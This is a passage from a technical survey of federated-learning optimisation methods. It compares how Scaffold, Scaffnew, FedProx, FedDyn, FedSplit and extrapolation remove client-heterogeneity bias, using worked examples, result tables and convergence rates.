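In this work the inner rate decays and the outer rate usually stays constant. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, raise the inner rate for 1,000 steps, then lower it along a cosine curve to 5% of its peak. They keep the outer rate constant, use an outer momentum of 0.9, and average every 30 steps. *LACCO* (2026) also uses a cosine decay, and its tuned outer rate for DiLoCo is 0.7 with a momentum of 0.9. This momentum eventually multiplies a steady update by ten, so the server in effect scales the averaged change by about 7. This agrees with *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025), whose theory suggests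 that the outer rate should sometimes exceed 1, and that the momentum-adjusted rate plays a similar role when momentum is used.

Some methods, such as *AutoLoCo* (2026), also vary the number of inner steps between averages. *AutoLoCo* corrects the outer update based on how the sum of the inner learning rates since the last average compares with the sum over a standard interval. The sum since the last average is close to ηE, which also largely determines the bias in federated averaging.

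The inner learning rate decays in a way that can reduce the heterogeneity bias, but single-replica training uses the same cosine decay, so the decay is not specifically meant to correct for client differences. Charles and colleagues also divide each batch evenly among the replicas, which leaves little heterogeneity to correct. The table shows their evaluation loss with ordinary data-parallel training, which averages gradients at every step, and the percentage by which DiLoCo's loss differs.

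| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +1.1% |

The penalty for using eight replicas shrinks as the models grow, and two replicas slightly beat data-parallel training at the largest size shown. A single replica beats data-parallel training at every size even though there is nothing to average, so the outer momentum helps by itself. Because the replicas' data is so similar, the penalty for using eight probably comes from something other than heterogeneity, such as each replica's smaller batch.

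If the replicas had very different data, lowering the inner learning rate might not be enough. AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its size, which each replica computes from its own data. A replica with large gradients would therefore count for less in the average than its assigned weight. A smaller learning rate would not correct this, because it shrinks all the updates together. The same is true when clients take unequal numbers of steps.

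### Whether runs last long enough

Most current federated runs of neural networks probably end before the bias becomes the main limit on training loss. The recent experiments above last 100 to 1,000 rounds. *FedAdaVR* (2026) trains on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds with IID data and up to 1,500 with non-IID data. It reports average accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds because accuracy still fluctuates noticeably. In the experiments of Charles and Konečný, runs with small client learning rates could take many thousands of rounds to catch up with runs that used large ones.

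The sum of the learning rates over all local steps gives a rough check on whether training has run long enough to converge. In a direction of curvature λ, the initial error starts to shrink noticeably only when λ times this sum reaches about 1. At a rate of 0.0003 over 500 rounds, even 100 local steps per round give a sum of only 15, so directions with curvature well below 1/15 have hardly begun to converge. The model may already be close to its biased limit in steep directions, but the remaining error in flat directions can easily add more to the loss than the bias does.

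DiLoCo runs can have even fewer rounds. *Outer-Momentum Restarting in High-Dimensional Two-Phase Optimization* (2026) trains a 150-million-parameter model for 12,500 inner steps and averages every 64 to 2,048 steps, which gives 6 to 195 rounds.

The bias is more likely to matter for convex models, such as those in the tag-prediction task and the support vector machine, for long runs, and for clients that differ strongly. Near the end of training, one can repeat Mo and colleagues' test on a particular model by switching to one local step per round at the same client rate and comparing the training loss with that of an unchanged run. If only some clients take part in each round, the switch also reduces the noise from sampling them, so the comparison should use models averaged over many rounds.

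## Methods that reach the solution without decay

Plain federated averaging moves away from the solution w* because the clients' own gradients there are usually not zero. If each client subtracted ∇F_k(w*) from every gradient it computes, no client starting at w* would move, and w* would be a fixed point for any learning rate and any E. Clients do not know ∇F_k(w*) in advance, but they can estimate it during training.

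### Control variates

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, proposed the best-known method of this kind. Each client keeps a vector c_k, called a control variate, which estimates its own gradient. The server keeps their average, c. A local step becomes

w_k ← w_k − η(∇F_k(w_k) − c_k + c).

At the end of the round, the client replaces c_k with the average of the gradients ∇F_k that it computed along the way. It does not need to store them, because their average equals c_k − c + (w − w_k)/(ηE). (In a second version, the client computes a fresh gradient at the shared model instead. This can be more stable but costs an extra pass over the data.)

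In the example with curvatures 1 and 4 and minima at 0 and 1, the clients' gradients at w* = 0.8 are 0.8 and −0.8. If a round starts at 0.8 with control variates c₁ = 0.8, c₂ = −0.8 and c = 0, client 1's corrected gradient is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and client 2's is −0.8 + 0.8 = 0. Neither client moves in any of its E steps, and the control variates don't change.

If the losses are strongly convex and η is below 1/L, w* is also the only possible fixed point. Suppose a round changes neither the model nor the control variates. Client k's gradients then average to c_k, so its corrected gradients average to c, and every client moves by −ηEc. Since the shared model does not change, c must be zero, and each client ends where it started. A local step brings any two points closer together, so a client can return to its starting point only if none of its steps move it. Its gradient there is therefore c_k.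 These gradients average to c = 0, so the shared model is w*.

The control variates usually start at zero, which makes the first round identical to plain federated averaging. Here are both methods with η = 0.1 and E = 10, started at w = 0:

| Round | Plain averaging | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 0.585 | 0.685 |
| 5 | 0.604 | 0.794 |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.800 |

Scaffold's error is multiplied by 0.38 each round, so it gets within 0.001 of the solution in 7 rounds. Plain averaging with the decaying rate 0.1/r takes 361 rounds. Gradient descent at η = 0.1 takes 24, though it computes only one gradient per client per round.

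More local steps do not always help. With E = 100, Scaffold needs about 90 rounds to reach the same accuracy. With that many steps, each client spends most of the round at the minimum of its corrected loss, where the gradient of its uncorrected loss is exactly c_k − c. The average gradient over the round is therefore close to c_k − c, so the correction hardly changes between rounds.

For strongly convex losses and exact gradients, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that Scaffold converges in order κ + N/m rounds, up to logarithmic factors, when m of the N clients take part in each round. The bound does not depend on how much the clients differ. The κ term is no better than for gradient descent, partly because the proof requires client rates of at most about 1/(81LE), which are so small that clients hardly move in a round. The example above uses a much larger rate and still converges.

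A better result holds for quadratic losses. Let δ bound the difference between any client's Hessian and the average Hessian. With full participation and exact gradients, the number of rounds is of order (L + δE)/(μE), so increasing the number of local steps E reduces the number of rounds until E is about L/δ. The corrected gradient is approximately the gradient of F plus an error (H_k − H)(w_k − w). This error comes only from differences in curvature and is zero if the client does not move.

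Their experiments included logistic regression on EMNIST, an extended set of handwritten characters, with 20 of 100 clients taking part in each round. The table lists the number of rounds needed to reach 50% test accuracy, with the client learning rate tuned for each algorithm. One pass over the local data takes five steps.

| Passes per round | Plain, sorted by label | Scaffold, sorted by label | Plain, IID | Scaffold, IID |
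|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 83 | 60 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 6 | 7 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 4 | 4 |

Scaffold was much faster than plain averaging on the sorted data, but both did best with a single pass. Sending one full gradient per round, with no local steps, took 317 rounds, so Scaffold with ten passes was only slightly faster. On IID data there was little to correct, and Scaffold and plain averaging were about equally fast except with one pass.

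Scaffold's main drawback is that clients must store c_k between rounds and take part repeatedly. A client that participates only once never uses the gradient information it computed. In a similar test on the sorted data, reducing participation from 20% to 1% raised the number of rounds needed to reach 45% accuracy from 143 to 790. Scaffold also sends two vectors in each direction, the model and the control variate. If every client takes part, sending the model alone is enough, because each client can update its correction from the new shared model.

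### Fewer rounds than gradient descent

Mishchenko, Malinovsky and colleagues (2022), in *ProxSkip*, changed when the clients communicate and obtained a better guarantee. Their federated method, Scaffnew, uses the local step

w_k ← w_k − η(∇F_k(w_k) − h_k),

where the h_k average to zero and play the role of c_k − c. After each step, a shared coin flip decides whether the server averages the models, which happens with probability p. When it does, each client adds (p/η)(w̄ − w_k) to h_k, where w̄ is the new average and w_k is the client's model just before averaging. The expected number of local steps per round is 1/p.

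The proof tracks the squared distance of the models from w* plus (η/p)² times the squared error of the h_k. In each step, the gradient update multiplies the first part by at most 1 − ημ, and the occasional averaging multiplies the second by 1 − p² in expectation. The whole therefore shrinks at least by the factor

1 − min(ημ, p²).

As long as p² is above ημ, communicating less often does not worsen this bound. With η = 1/L and p = 1/√κ, the two terms are equal. To reduce the error to a fraction ε of its initial value, the method then needs about κ log(1/ε) local steps but only about √κ log(1/ε) rounds, while gradient descent needs about κ log(1/ε) rounds.

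In the earlier two-client example with a second parameter of curvature 0.01, gradient descent needed 576 rounds to cut its error 100-fold. The largest client curvature is 4, so κ for the clients is 400, and Scaffnew should average every 20 steps. The bound then gives about 184 rounds, but heavy-ball momentum would need only about 36 with no local steps. Mishchenko and colleagues acknowledge that accelerated gradient descent already has the √κ dependence. They proved that simple local steps can match it without assuming that the clients are similar. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) restates the result and notes that it matches the known lower bound on communication.

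The random number of steps seems to matter mainly for the proof. *Local Exact-Diffusion for Decentralized Optimization and Learning* (2023) compares Scaffnew with a related method that takes a fixed number of steps, and finds their performance "strikingly similar". In Mishchenko and colleagues' logistic regression experiment, Scaffold with tuned parameters also converged as fast as Scaffnew. Scaffnew was much faster only when each method used the learning rate from its own theory, which is much larger for Scaffnew. The best average number of local steps was 300, compared with a predicted 100, and 1,000 was too many.

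### Proximal terms and dynamic regularisation

FedProx limits client drift by having each client minimise

F_k(u) + (1/2s)‖u − w‖²,

where w is the shared model and s is the step size. The quadratic term has no slope at w itself, so a client that starts at w* still moves.

Pathak and Wainwright proved that FedProx with a constant s has the wrong fixed point in general. When client k minimizes its proximal objective, it moves from the shared model by −s∇F_k(w_k), so at a fixed point the gradients cancel at the clients' separate models instead of at the shared one. In the two-client example with s = 1, client 1 moves half the distance to its own minimum and client 2 moves four fifths, so the fixed point is 0.8/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.615. This is barely closer to the correct solution than the 0.604 from plain averaging with η = 0.1 and E = 10.

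FedDyn, from Acar, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning Based on Dynamic Regularization*, adds the missing linear term. Each client stores a vector g_k, the gradient of its loss at its own latest model, and minimises

F_k(u) − ⟨g_k, u⟩ + (α/2)‖u − w‖².

At the minimum w_k, the derivative is zero, so the client's new gradient is g_k − α(w_k − w). The client can update g_k with this formula without computing another gradient. The server keeps the average h of the stored gradients and sets the new model to the average of the w_k minus h/α.

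If the models and stored gradients converge, g_k stops changing, which requires w_k = w for every client. The server's update then requires h = 0. At the limit, h is also the average of the gradients ∇F_k(w), so that average is zero and w is a stationary point of F. In the example, the stored gradients at w* = 0.8 are 0.8 and −0.8. Client 1 then minimises a function with derivative (1 + α)(u − 0.8) and client 2 one with derivative (4 + α)(u − 0.8), so both stay at 0.8 for any α > 0.

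FedDyn's local update is also close to Scaffold's. A gradient step on FedDyn's local objective subtracts g_k from the client's gradient, much as Scaffold subtracts c_k, and adds a pull back toward the shared model. The linear term in the objective corrects the fixed point, and the quadratic term controls how far the client's model moves from the shared one.

Acar and colleagues prove that FedDyn converges at a linear rate for strongly convex losses when α is chosen suitably. After T rounds, the error is of order √(N/m)/T for convex losses, and the squared gradient norm is of order (N/m)/T for non-convex ones. The proof assumes that clients solve their local problems exactly. FedDyn needs the same client memory as Scaffold but sends only the model.

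### Operator splitting

FedSplit, which Pathak and Wainwright proposed in 2020, repairs the proximal method differently. It comes from operator splitting, a family of methods that handle the parts of a problem separately. Here the parts are the clients' losses and the requirement that all clients agree. Each client keeps its own vector z_k, and the server's model w is their average. A round has three steps:

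1. Client k finds the minimiser u_k of F_k(u) + (1/2s)‖u − (2w − z_k)‖².
2. It replaces z_k with z_k + 2(u_k − w).
3. The server averages the new z_k.

At a fixed point, u_k = w for every client. Setting the derivative in the first step to zero then gives z_k = w − s∇F_k(w). Because the z_k average to w, averaging this equation over clients gives ∇F(w) = 0. In the example with s = ½, the fixed point is w = 0.8, with z₁ = 0.4 and z₂ = 1.2. Client 1's first step is centred at 2(0.8) − 0.4 = 1.2 and client 2's at 2(0.8) − 1.2 = 0.4, and both steps return 0.8.

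For strongly convex losses and s = 1/√(μL), the error falls by a factor of at least (√κ + 1)/(√κ − 1) per round. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of √κ log(1/ε) rounds, as with Scaffnew. But if each local solution has an error of up to b, the guarantee allows a remaining error of up to (√κ + 1)b. In the logistic regression experiment, taking one or five gradient steps per local problem left a visible error, while taking ten tracked the exact method to an accuracy better than 10⁻⁶.

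Part of that error comes from where the local solver starts. Pathak and Wainwright start it at 2w − z_k, which is not the solution to the local problem even when w = w*. If it started at w instead, its gradient at the fixed point would be zero, so it would stay at w* for any number of steps, though this alone would not prove convergence.

FedSplit's theory depends heavily on strong convexity. Malekmohammadi and colleagues show that its local update can bring all pairs of points closer by a fixed factor only if the losses are strongly convex. They propose a more stable variant, FedPi, that moves only halfway to FedSplit's next point. With full participation and a constant step size, FedPi converges for any convex losses that have a solution. On smooth, strongly convex losses, it is slower than FedSplit by a factor of about √2.

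FedPi and FedDyn are the same algorithm when every client takes part and solves its problem exactly. With s = 1/α and v_k = w + g_k/α, both methods replace v_k with v_k − w_k plus the average of 2w_j − v_j over all clients.

These corrections can also help on non-convex problems. In the earlier example with client losses x²/2 and −x²/2, plain averaging diverges at every constant learning rate. With α = 2 and stored gradients starting at zero, FedDyn moves the model from 1 to 5/3 in the first round and to 4/3 in the second, where it stays. The quadratic term outweighs the second client's downward curvature, so that client's problem has a minimum, and the linear terms bring the two clients' minima to the same point.

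Zhang and colleagues designed FedPD for such cases. It makes the squared gradient smaller than ε in on the order of 1/ε rounds for smooth losses whose average is bounded below, and needs fewer rounds when the clients' gradients are similar. They also prove that no method in a broad class that includes federated averaging can do better than order 1/ε in general. According to Acar and colleagues, FedPD requires either all clients or none to take part in a round, which makes it impractical for phones.

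### Combining two learning rates

Richardson–Romberg extrapolation leaves the local steps alone and corrects the result afterwards. For small steps, the heterogeneity bias is proportional to η, so doubling the rate doubles the bias. Mangold and colleagues therefore run federated averaging at η and at 2η and combine the results as

2w̃(η) − w̃(2η).

The first-order errors cancel. In the two-client example with ten local steps, this gives:

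| Rates | Fixed point at lower rate | Fixed point at higher rate | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.604 | 0.528 | 0.680 |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.690 | 0.604 | 0.776 |
| 0.005 and 0.01 | 0.789 | 0.778 | 0.8002 |

In the middle row, the error falls from 0.110 for the better run to 0.024, and in the last row it falls from 0.011 to 0.0002. It falls much less in the first row because the clients get so close to their own minima that the bias is no longer proportional to η.

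With noisy gradients, Mangold and colleagues combine the two runs in every round and average the combinations over the whole run. They prove that the remaining bias is of order η²E² + η^(3/2)E if η is small enough and at most 1/(2E). The combination also cancels the leading shift caused by noise, which no control variate does. However, combining independent runs gives about six times the variance of the run at the lower rate, which is why the averaging is needed.

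One can vary the number of local steps instead of the rate. The correct combination of runs with E and 2E steps is

((2E − 1)/E) w̃(E) − ((E − 1)/E) w̃(2E).

(The paper's weights, (2E − 1)/(E − 1) and −1, do not sum to one. For η = 0.01 and E = 10, they give 0.889 in the example, while the corrected weights give 0.7997.) This version cancels only the heterogeneity bias, because the leading shift caused by noise does not depend on E.

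In the earlier comparison, extrapolation did better than Scaffold on noisy IID data but removed only part of the heterogeneity bias. Those runs used a learning rate of 0.01 and 10 or 100 local steps per round. With 100 steps, ηE is 1, twice the theorem's limit. The two-client example also has some error left at ηE = ½ and much more at ηE = 1.

Extrapolation doesn't require clients to store anything between rounds, so it works even if a client never returns. However, it requires a second training run, which doubles computation and communication. The theorem also assumes strongly convex losses. Two runs of a neural network may reach unrelated parameters, and combining them could then produce a useless model.

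### Gradient noise still leaves scatter

With a constant learning rate, none of these methods stops noisy gradients from moving the model around. In the two-client example with η = 0.1, E = 10 and a noise standard deviation of 1 per gradient, Scaffold's model fluctuates around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.129. Plain averaging fluctuates almost as much, with a standard deviation of 0.126 around 0.604.

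For Scaffnew, Mishchenko and colleagues bound the remaining squared error by about ησ²/μ when p² is at least ημ. This bound does not shrink as the number of clients N grows, although the error did in their experiments. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) proves that the leading term of this error for Scaffold is of order ησ²/(Nμ). Smaller terms that do not shrink with N limit the benefit of adding clients.

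The experiments compared Scaffold with plain averaging for between 10 and 10,000 clients, at η = 0.05 and E = 100. Half the clients had data from one synthetic source and half from another. Scaffold beat plain averaging in every setting, and its error fell as the number of clients grew. The improvement stopped at about 1,000 clients for logistic regression but continued for linear regression. This fits the theory, in which the limit comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which are zero for linear regression. The noise-induced shift remains under Scaffold, with the same leading term as in plain averaging.

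The 2025 analysis shows how to control noise without a schedule. To get within a distance ε of the solution, a user sets a constant learning rate η proportional to ε² and increases the number of local steps E so that ηE stays about the same. The number of rounds then grows only like log(1/ε). Plain averaging could not reach the target this way, because its heterogeneity bias would stay almost unchanged with ηE fixed. A user can also run Scaffold at a large learning rate and lower the rate only once noise limits further progress.

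### Costs and comparisons with plain averaging

The next table compares the methods for strongly convex losses. The last column assumes exact gradients and full participation.

| Method | Kept on each client | Vectors sent each way per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Control variate | 2, or 1 with full participation | κ log(1/ε) |
| Scaffnew | Control variate | 1 | √κ log(1/ε) |
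| FedDyn | Gradient | 1 | Order log(1/ε) |
| FedSplit | Vector z_k | 1 | √κ log(1/ε), with accurate local solutions |
| Extrapolation | Nothing | 2, one for each run | Some bias remains |

Scaffold's advantage over plain averaging is less consistent for neural networks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a two-layer network on EMNIST for 1,000 rounds with data sorted by label, and Scaffold reached 80.1% test accuracy against 78.7% for plain averaging. But on many realistic datasets, Scaffold performs about as well as plain averaging.

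Acar and colleagues report larger gains for FedDyn. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, it reached 80.7% accuracy in 232 rounds, compared with 297 for Scaffold and 863 for plain averaging. But its advantage over plain averaging was just as large on IID data, where it took 240 rounds to reach 82.3% and plain averaging took 994. Most of the speed-up therefore probably does not come from removing the heterogeneity bias.

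In experiments by Malekmohammadi and colleagues, FedSplit, FedPi and averaging with one local step came closest to the solution on least squares, as the theory predicts. On a convolutional network trained on MNIST, however, the best results came from plain averaging with many local steps and from FedRP, another splitting method. With a constant step size, FedRP has the same wrong fixed points as FedProx, so neither method is guaranteed to reach the solution even on convex problems.
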